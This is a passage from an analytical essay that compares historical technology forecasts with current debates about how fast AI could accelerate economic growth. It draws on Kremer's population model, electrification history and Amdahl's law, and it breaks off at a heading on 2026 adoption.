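T₂ is the temperature of the steam and T₁ the temperature at which it condenses, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 200°C (473 kelvin) and a condenser at 30°C (303 kelvin), the limit on efficiency is 1 − 303/473, or 36 per cent. A good engine of the time burned 2 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, which made it between 10 and 11 per cent efficient. A forecaster who knew nothing about future designs could therefore have said that no engine working between those temperatures would use less than about 0.6 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower.

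Popper accepted some of this. He wrote in the same preface that his argument applies to history only so far as the growth of knowledge influences it, and that economists can still predict what will happen under given conditions. For example, they could forecast that mines will buy more engines if engines burn less coal. His argument rules out a forecast made in 1700 that Londoners would take the train to Brighton in 1850, because it depends on inventions nobody had made.

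### Acting from 1500, 1750 or 1800

Even a correct forecast may be useless to the person who makes it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu cited the economist Robin Hanson's question of what someone in the 1500s, with only the knowledge of the time, could have done to make today's world better by their own standards. Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, can't think of a good answer. He expects us to be in a worse position, because he thinks the world will change far more before technology stops advancing than it has since the 1500s.

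Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, moves the question to 1750. Unlike the person in 1500, who has no forecast to act on, the person in 1750 already knows that industry is coming and will be very important. It still isn't clear what they should do to improve life in 2000.

Someone in Britain in 1800 who wanted to reduce animal suffering would have had more specific things to predict. Steam engines were already in use, so they might have guessed that machines would replace horses. They would have been right eventually, but the railways first created more work for horses, which took goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses in Britain kept rising for about a century. They could also have looked at the growth of fishing and whaling and feared, with good reason, for wild animals. They could hardly have predicted factory farms, which partly depended on vitamins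 and antibiotics, or laboratories that experiment on millions of animals a year.

The worst suffering therefore came from sources that a reformer in 1800 had no reason to examine. But that reformer could still have done some good without foreseeing antibiotics. Britain passed its first law against cruelty to farm animals in 1822, and the first society to enforce it, which still exists, began work in 1824.

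Patel answered Besiroglu with a similar case. British abolitionists in the eighteenth century persuaded their country that slavery was wrong, and the British Empire then used its power to suppress it elsewhere. Patel thinks that without the abolitionists, slavery could in principle have lasted to the present day.

Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-founder, replied that slavery would have ended anyway. He thinks some historical outcomes, such as which languages people speak and which religions they follow, depend on who acted and when, while others depend mostly on economic conditions. He puts slavery in the second group because industry made forced labour less efficient and people who grew richer could afford to act on their preference for equality. Russia, for instance, freed its serfs in the 1860s without Britain forcing it to.

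Patel responded with the example of Rome. Perhaps a fifth of the people under Roman rule were slaves, and a historian he had interviewed attributed this to Rome's advanced economy. On this account, slavery declined in Europe after the empire fell because the economy became simpler. If so, economic progress does not reliably work against slavery.

The American South is also a problem for Erdil's argument. Slave plantations there were still very profitable in 1860, and it took a war to end them. Forced labour ended in Russia without British pressure, but that doesn't mean it would have ended everywhere.

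Even if Patel is right about the cause, the abolitionists' success only partly answers Hanson. They formed their London committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. They were fighting an existing practice, saw results within fifty years, and did not have to foresee a new technology. One of the most important technologies for their cause, Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, took nearly everyone by surprise. It made the kind of cotton that grew across the American South cheap to clean, and the number of slaves in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

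### Smith, Ricardo and Jevons

Three British economists wrote about the limits to growth during the Industrial Revolution. They knew as much about the economy as anyone at the time, so their mistakes are a fair guide to what an informed person could have foreseen.

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year Watt's first commercial engines started running. He understood why output was rising. When workers divide a job into small steps, each gets quicker at their own step and may think of a machine to do it. A larger market lets them divide the work further. Smith also knew about steam engines, and told a story about a boy who had to open and close an engine's valve, and tied a string to it so that the engine would do this itself and he could play. But Smith mentioned the engine only as an example of how workers improve machines. He did not suggest that steam would change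 the economy. He thought a country would eventually acquire all the wealth that its soil, climate and position allowed, and that wages and profits would then both be low.

Two of Smith's figures show how uneven his foresight was. He wrote that the population of the American colonies doubled every 20 to 25 years, while Britain's would take at least 500. America's population kept doubling about every 25 years until the Civil War. Smith's guess that America might yield more in taxes than Britain in little more than a century was also good, since American output overtook Britain's in the 1870s. Both population figures extended existing trends, but Britain's growth soon sped up, and its population doubled between 1801 and 1851.

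David Ricardo gave the fullest account of why growth should stop, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). As a population grows, it has to farm worse land. Ricardo imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same labour and capital. If wages take 60 quarters on each grade, a farmer makes a profit of 40 while people farm only the best land. Once they need the third grade, a farmer there makes only 20. Farmers compete for the better land until they make 20 there as well, and landlords collect the difference as rent. When profits get low enough, nobody has a reason to invest and the economy stops growing.

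Better methods can undo this. If they raise every yield by 25 percent, the third grade produces 100 quarters and profits return to 40. Ricardo knew that improvements in farming and machinery would delay the end of growth from time to time, but he expected diminishing returns to outweigh them eventually. He was right about the mechanism but underestimated how fast improvements would come relative to diminishing returns. Later in the century, railways and steamships also brought cheap grain from North America, in effect adding a huge area of good land, and British rents fell.

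Ricardo was more accurate about one effect of machines. In the 1821 edition he withdrew his earlier view that machinery benefits everyone and argued that it could leave workers worse off. The earnings of hand-loom weavers collapsed over the next two decades.

William Stanley Jevons worked more like a modern forecaster. In *The Coal Question* (1865) he calculated how long Britain's coal would last. Britain had mined 83.6 million tons in 1861, and a geologist had estimated that about 83,500 million tons lay within reach. If output stayed constant, the coal would last 1,000 years. But output had been growing at about 3.5 per cent a year, and if that growth continued, the coal would run out in little more than a century.

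| Year | Output if growth continued (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1891 | 235 | 185 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1961 | 2,607 | about 190 |

The projection was almost exact after ten years, 50% too high after forty, and about fourteen times the actual figure after a hundred. Jevons used it to show that growth at this rate could not last. He predicted that coal would become more expensive and that Britain would lose its lead to countries with more coal. American coal output overtook Britain's in 1899. Jevons also saw that more efficient engines would increase the demand for coal, because more people would find an engine worth buying.

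Jevons was wrong about what would replace coal. He dismissed petroleum because he thought the supply was small and uncertain. British coal mining shrank in the twentieth century largely because customers switched to oil and gas, and much of the coal he worried about is still underground.

Smith and Ricardo assumed that an economy could not outgrow its land for long, which had been true of every economy before theirs. Jevons assumed that industry could not do without coal, which was true when he wrote. All three had good grounds for their mistaken assumptions, and a Roman would have had even better grounds for predicting that the future would resemble the past.

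### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Predictions by famous individuals are a poor sample, because people remember the best and worst and forget the rest. Several researchers have therefore collected long lists of forecasts and scored them all.

The most studied list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It names 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable success and 2 meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45 of the 100 had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

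The forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite television were the most accurate. Those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining were among the least accurate. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field had much more than half correct. Albright attributes this higher accuracy to trends that people could already see in 1967, since these technologies had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable.

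The significance of the 45 per cent success rate depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers their confidence from a second list in the book. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 1/6 and 5/6. If Kahn and Wiener considered each of the main 100 more likely than any of these, they gave each a probability above 83 per cent, and at least 83 should have come true. On this reading, they were far more overconfident than most people. People with no training are typically right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a hard or fairly hard general-knowledge question.

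Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so this may be a harsh reading. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations. So we can't tell whether getting 45 right took unusual foresight or only ordinary knowledge.

A stricter test gave a similar result. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 reports, including *The Year 2000*. Each looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as a success only if the gap between the predicted date and the actual event was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the 32 forecasts checked from *The Year 2000*, 12 were right, or 37.5 per cent. Across all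 the reports, 35 per cent were right.

### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky commissioned a project, described in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, to find out how well people predict the future when they simply think about it with some care. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, and chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a small firm, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The firm marked each one as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and sorted the predictions by whether they were about technology itself or its effects on the economy and culture.

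The last column below comes from subtracting the technology predictions from the total. All the figures leave out ambiguous cases.

| Writer | All predictions correct | About technology itself | About its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

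Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, but he also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein got credit for predicting that nobody would have invented time travel. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let someone run a business from Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983.

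Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction, from 1 for something people already knew to 5 for something no trend pointed to. Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24, and Heinlein 1 out of 17. Asimov's and Clarke's successes were therefore not limited to easy predictions.

Gavin Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Arb's report on the project, calls the three writers neither great nor terrible at prediction. Karnofsky is a little more positive. He thinks we shouldn't dismiss careful forecasts about AI just because they look far ahead, since people who put in so little effort got almost half of their interesting predictions right. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks all such forecasts are worthless, but it is less helpful for deciding which forecasts to believe.

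### How much depends on the scorer

The programmer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. By his count, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3 per cent of the time and the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent.

Kurzweil's supporters rate 86 per cent of 147 of Kurzweil's predictions as successes, counting 115 as correct and including another 12 that were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the same list. Two other groups scored predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Karnofsky reports that about half of those for 2009 were true, and that 52 per cent of those for 2019 were plainly false.

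Scorers can disagree this much because so many forecasts are vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists this among several reasons it is hard to learn from past forecasts. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and the information needed to check their forecasts is often missing. Hit rates are therefore hard to compare across studies. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the same people applied the same rules throughout.

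Luu also compared good forecasters with bad ones. The bad ones applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about, and did not examine their past errors. The better ones, including the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their own field very well. However, Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that in a large set of American predictions, general technical expertise made little difference to accuracy and expertise in the particular subject made none. Luu admits to choosing the good forecasters from memory, so he probably picked experts who had turned out to be right. Wise's comparison doesn't have that problem, so it deserves more weight.

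### Quantities, dates and uses

Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical changes. The same was true for all three science-fiction writers. Together they were right about technology 51 per cent of the time and about its effects on the economy and culture 35 per cent of the time.

Effects are hard to predict even when the technology already exists and the forecast covers only a few years. Erdil gives the example of the British government, which expected before the Second World War that the bombing of its cities would cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first few weeks. According to Erdil, there were fewer in six years of war than the government had expected in the first three weeks. Bombers that flew by day got shot down, those that flew by night usually missed, and firefighters put out many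 of the fires. The government based its estimate partly on air raids in the First World War. It had to assume that each ton of bombs would do as much harm as it had then, but the harm depended on how people would defend themselves.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins found something similar when she applied her strict rule about dates. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for computer models, 30 per cent for scenarios and 16 per cent for expert opinion.

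This lead for numerical trends is uncertain because half of the successes came from one NASA report, which got 19 out of 28 forecasts right. Without that report, the rate for numerical trends falls to about 38 per cent, the same as for models. All but one of the expert-opinion forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so their low score may reflect that report more than the method.

Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and those for ten years ahead 34 per cent. This doesn't show that the longer forecasts were as accurate, because Mullins's rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a thirty-year one.

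Numerical forecasts often failed too. Forecasts about the economy, many of them figures for national output, succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of any subject. Forecasts about population did best, at 41 per cent, probably because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are already alive. Popper's argument applies much more strongly to economic output than to population, because output depends on what people invent and how they use it.

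Trends are useful when a forecaster has measured them properly and knows what causes them. Kurzweil, who also relied on trends, wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. People's remaining life expectancy would then grow faster than they aged. Luu points out that American life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years a year, so the rate would have had to increase fivefold in a decade. There was no sign of such an acceleration in the record, because life expectancy had risen roughly linearly or more slowly since 1950.

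There is less evidence about whether people can predict the order of events. Kahn and Wiener called both business computers and human hibernation very likely, so no one could tell from their list that by 2000 computers would be in wide use and hibernation would not. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he added that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People at the time considered chess one of the harder things a mind can do, and many expected everyday tasks to be easy for a machine that could master it. Instead, as Erdil notes, many of AI's early successes were in complex reasoning, while picking up a cup remained difficult for decades.

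### Recent forecasts about AI

Newer forecasts about AI are easier to score because many give dates and probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The specialists' median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

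The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things it could measure had been about two thirds as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, events the story places two years away would take three. Most of its predictions about what kinds of systems companies would build and how people would use them were on schedule, however.

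In both cases, people roughly agreed on what would happen but were wrong about the speed. The superforecasters expected a gold medal to take thirteen years, and it took three. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked its question three years before the outcome was known, while the AI Futures Project forecast less than a year ahead and graded its own predictions.

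## What AI forecasters conclude from the Industrial Revolution

Forecasters disagree far more about how AI will affect economic growth than about when it will win a mathematics medal. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Ajeya Cotra tried to explain why. Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024 and regularly talks to people on every side of the question. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that thoughtful people's estimates range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to a peak of 1,000 per cent a year or more. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years. An extra 0.3 points would cut that to about 30 years, and growth of 1,000 per cent would cut it to three and a half months.

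Part of the gap comes from people using terms loosely. Cotra once sat on a panel whose moderator asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, would exist by 2030. About seven of the ten panellists thought so, but eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked some of them how both could be true, they switched to a much weaker definition of AGI, close to the products already on sale.

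But she thinks the two sides disagree mainly because they draw on different periods of history. Both take an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. People who expect little change look at the last 150 years, when the richest economies grew at about 2 per cent a year through one invention after another. Those who expect explosive growth look at the last 10,000 years, when growth sped up enormously. Both sides agree that the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate, but they disagree about whether that could happen again.

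### Steady growth through electricity and computers

Even on the gradual reading of history, living standards rise greatly, because growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies income about nineteenfold in 150 years. In that time people acquired electric light, washing machines, radio, television and computers, but none of these lifted growth permanently above the trend. Many economists conclude that growth would have slowed without new technology, and that each invention helps to keep it at 2 per cent. AI could be the next invention to do this.

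Electricity is the case AI forecasters know best. In 1990, economists were puzzled that computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) pointed out that electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity. Electric bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

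The first four shares below are calculated from the horsepower figures for American factories in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. The last two come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
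| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Devine (1983) notes that by 1929, 45 years had passed since the first electric motor ran in a factory. Factories were slow to electrify more because of their buildings than because of the motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Architects stacked the floors around the engine to keep the shafts short. At first, owners who bought electric motors attached them to sections of the old shafting, so each motor drove a group of machines.

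The larger gain came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order the work was done, use lighter walls because no shafting hung from them, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. They usually needed a new factory to get these benefits, and few wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. Electricity from power companies also remained fairly expensive until the First World War.

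For about thirty years, American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright attribute only part of this to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the war, and hourly wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, which gave owners another reason to reorganise.

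Electricity did show up in the productivity figures, but four decades late. Anyone who dismissed it in 1910 would have been proved wrong by 1925. The gains were much larger in manufacturing than in the private economy as a whole. The same measure of efficiency rose by 76 per cent over the decade in manufacturing but by only 22 per cent, or 2 per cent a year, overall, because farming and other sectors improved more slowly. Computers later followed a similar path. American productivity grew faster for about a decade from the mid-1990s and then slowed again. Some economists still thought that electrification and computers had little in common, and *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison against them.

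Jason Crawford's *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024) finds that steam power also spread slowly. Crawford imagines someone who sees Newcomen's engine in 1712 and predicts that engines will replace horses everywhere. That person would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt the engine widely. The early engine's motion was so uneven that the best way to run a mill with it was to pump water back uphill to turn a water wheel.

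Crawford expects AI to take decades to spread. He reasons that each transition has been faster than the last, since farming took thousands of years and industry took centuries. Two transitions are weak evidence for a trend, and the length of each depends on the dates chosen for its start and end. Crawford is also only partly a gradualist. Growth rose from hundredths of a per cent in the Stone Age to fractions of a per cent under farming and a few per cent under industry, and he considers sustained growth above 10 per cent a reasonable guess for what comes next.

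### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument about AI on the lesson of electricity. In a 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they describe four stages between a technical advance and its effects. Researchers improve a model, companies build products from it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

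They therefore expect slow effects even if AI itself improves quickly, and they told readers not to treat the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 as support for their view. They also doubt that AI systems could escape these limits by improving their own design, because most of the limits lie outside the systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, Narayanan said that AI will transform the economy "over decades".

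Some of the limits concern how AI learns. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed whether AI could avoid this slow real-world learning by training on games and simulations, then applying those skills to messier work. Narayanan agreed that if this worked, it would be strong evidence against his view.

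The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions, because the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy AI software. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that many people use AI only a little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, though they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

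A doctor who types a treatment plan into a chatbot is much like a factory owner who attached a motor to the old shafts. Both could act quickly because they left the rest of the organisation unchanged. If David's history is a good guide, most of the gain would come later, from hospitals redesigned around AI.

Cotra accepts that the last cautious employer may take a very long time to automate. She worries more about where the first very large effects will occur. That may be inside AI companies, where few regulations apply and everyone already knows how to use the product. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

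In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and output but not to deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before using AI.

### Kremer's model of accelerating growth

Cotra roughly estimates that the world economy grew by about 0.1 per cent a year in 3000 BC. By that standard, 2 per cent is extremely fast. People who emphasise the longer record usually explain the acceleration by a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

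The economist Michael Kremer put this loop into a simple model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It has three parts:

1. Output depends on technology and on the number of people who work a fixed amount of land: Y = A × P^a. Here Y is output, A is the level of technology and P is population. The number a lies between 0 and 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.
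2. Whenever people have more than they need to survive, the population grows until income falls back to that level. An improvement of 1 per cent in A therefore supports about 1/(1 − a) per cent more people. If a is two thirds, that is 3 per cent.
3. Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can use it. The growth rate of A is therefore g × P, where g measures how inventive people are.

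Together these give:

growth rate of P = g × P / (1 − a)

In Kremer's model, a population twice as large grows at twice the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, rather than the same time as it would with steady growth. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after it 250. All the later doublings together would take another 1,000 years, and the population would then be infinite. Since that can't happen, some part of the model has to fail before then.

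A rough test is whether the growth rate divided by population stays constant. The figures below use Kremer's population estimates up to 1990 and a world population of 8.2 billion in 2025.

| Period | Typical population | Growth per year | Growth per year for each 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 210 million | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 1500–1800 | 620 million | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 1900–1960 | 2.2 billion | 1.0% | 0.05% |
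| 1960–1990 | 4.0 billion | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| 1990–2025 | 6.6 billion | 1.2% | 0.02% |

The last column hardly changed from 1500 to 1990, while the population rose more than twelvefold, which is a good result for such a simple model. The lower figure for the first millennium may reflect a poor fit or poor estimates. Cotra reports that people on the gradual side tend to distrust all such long-run data. Their distrust is reasonable for the years before 1500, because nobody counted most of the people then.

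Kremer also had a test that doesn't depend on growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, from Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most people should have made the most progress by 1500, and the regions did rank in that order. The largest landmass had printing and ocean-going ships, the Americas had farming and cities, mainland Australia had neither, and the Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tool than the mainlanders. The people of Flinders Island had died out. But the test compares only five places, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

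The model clearly fails after 1990. If the earlier pattern had held, a population of 6.6 billion would have grown by about 3 per cent a year. It grew by 1.2 per cent because people had fewer children as they became richer, which Kremer allowed for in a fuller version of the model. New ideas still made people richer, but greater wealth no longer led to more people who could have ideas. That would explain why growth accelerated for thousands of years and then settled near 2 per cent, so both sides may be right about their own period.

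### How AI might restart the loop

AI matters to this argument because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its AI. If the copies do research, extra wealth again produces extra researchers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra adds that machines would also have to do the physical work, including mining raw materials and building and repairing chip factories. She sees no reason why growth should stay near 2 per cent once AIs and robots can do everything needed to make more AIs and robots.

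She expects that in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at any task that can be done from a computer. She thinks such systems could be directing enough robots to close the loop a year or a few years later, though she is very uncertain about the robots. She thinks there is a good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers.

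Cotra recommends an essay by Tom Davidson of Forethought, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, because it distinguishes three feedback loops that people often confuse. In the fastest, AI improves only AI software. In a slower one, it also designs better chips. In the slowest and most powerful, it also builds the factories that make the chips. Most discussion concerns software, which AI companies could improve without building anything physical. The researcher Carl Shulman, who has argued for explosive growth in several long interviews, cites living things as evidence of how fast physics allows things to multiply. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour and flies multiply within weeks, while the world economy takes decades to double.

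Flies don't need a supply chain that covers several continents, though, so Shulman's comparison shows only that fast growth is physically possible. The argument also depends on machines replacing people almost completely. In the Industrial Revolution, machines took over work that had needed muscle, and people moved to work that needed thought. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what work would be left for people once machines can replace human brains too. If some essential work still needs people, their number limits growth, but if none does, the last 150 years are a poor guide because people were necessary throughout.

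### The "horsepower explosion"

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, reject both a future of 2 per cent growth and the usual account of how AI would end it. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that calling the change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Power did increase very quickly, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed in the same period, and people moved to cities. He thinks each of these changes may have been at least as important as the increase in power.

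British figures support him. Between 1700 and 1850, coal output rose about twentyfold, but the output of the whole economy rose only about sixfold. A forecaster in 1700 who correctly predicted coal output and assumed that everything else would grow in proportion would have overestimated the economy of 1850 by a factor of more than three.

Besiroglu and Erdil still expect growth of 30 per cent a year or more, at which an economy doubles in about two years and eight months. They think that people hold growth back today because investment can multiply machines but not workers. Erdil put numbers on this. Raising the amount of labour by 1 per cent raises output by about 0.6 per cent, while 1 per cent more capital (machines and buildings) raises it by about 0.3 per cent. The effect of a tenfold increase is then:

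- ten times the capital, 10^0.3, or about twice the output
- ten times the workers, 10^0.6, or about four times the output
- ten times both, 10^0.9, or about eight times the output

China accumulated capital rapidly during its decades of fastest growth, but its workforce grew much more slowly. With AI and robots, an economy could buy more labor as well as more capital.

Their disagreement with Cotra is smaller than it sounds from the slogans, since she too thinks the feedback loop must include physical work. They disagree mainly with people who expect AI to transform itself through software alone. Patel asked about a city of robot factories in the desert growing very fast while life elsewhere went on as before. Erdil found that far more plausible than an explosion confined to software, but thought it would be inefficient because the chip industry depends on materials and parts from all over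 the world. He expects rapid growth to spread widely, and to vary between countries mainly because of their regulations.

He uses Edison's light bulb to show how much else a technology needs before people can use it. Edison tested many filaments before he found a durable one. American homes in 1880 had no electricity, so Edison then had to build power stations and run cables to his customers. In 2025, Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work by about 2045, and Besiroglu thought it would take about a fifth less time.

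### How much one slow step can hold back

When people make some steps of a job faster, the steps they can't improve become the bottleneck. The effect is easy to calculate. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to argue that adding processors would help less than people hoped. Spinning took about 80 per cent of the labour in making cloth, so *s* is 0.8. A jenny that tripled a spinner's output would have multiplied cloth output per worker by 2.1. If spinning had taken no labour, *k* would be infinite and the gain would be 1/0.2, or fivefold, with any further gain having to come from better weaving.

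The same formula applies to AI research. Suppose AI takes over the coding and analysis, while people still choose the questions and wait for experiments to finish.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

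Increasing the share of the work AI can do from 80 to 99 per cent matters much more than making it faster at the first 80. Whether AI can reach that level depends largely on computing power, because AI researchers learn a great deal by running experiments, and good ideas don't make the chips run faster.

Besiroglu and Erdil think that computing power severely limits AI research. Besiroglu says that many kinds of software have become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, close to the rate of improvement in hardware, and that AI software began improving faster when companies started using much more computing power. Patel replies that two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind with less computing power. Erdil answers that a research group needs both good ideas and enough chips, and can be short of either.

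Patel also cited a survey in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with one thirtieth of their computing power. They said about a third as much as usual. Kokotajlo chose that fraction because he imagines AIs that do research and think thirty times as fast as people. With the same chips, they would have one thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. If the survey is right, they would make about a third of the normal progress in each hour of thought but fit thirty of those hours into one ordinary hour, so research would go about ten times as fast. If research needs ideas and experiments in fixed proportions, it would hardly speed up at all.

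Erdil distrusts the survey because a researcher who loses most of their chips can still borrow ideas from colleagues who have kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole field loses most of its chips. Besiroglu admits that the data on both sides are poor. Much of the disagreement about software comes from not knowing how well thinking can replace experiments.

Cotra's general reply is that the gradual side assumes bottlenecks without examining them. The particular bottlenecks she considers seem able to keep growth from peaking at 1,000 per cent a year, but they give no reason for it to level off at 2 or even 10 per cent. She also notes that each side can explain the other's mistake. The gradual side says that people always expect the next invention to change everything, and the other side says that people always find a bottleneck to believe in.

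Bottlenecks also attract effort, because removing one can be very profitable. Cheap thread made a faster loom valuable, and Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, twenty years after the spinning jenny. Early power looms worked badly, and Britain had only about 2,400 in 1813. By 1833 it had about 100,000. Both sides can cite this example, because weaving did catch up but took more than half a century.

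The calculation also limits how far output can rise, but not how quickly. A fivefold increase requires growth of 8.4 per cent a year if it takes twenty years, and 3.3 per cent if it takes fifty. An economy with a persistent bottleneck could still grow several times faster than usual for two decades before it slowed.

### Adoption, research and revenue in 2026

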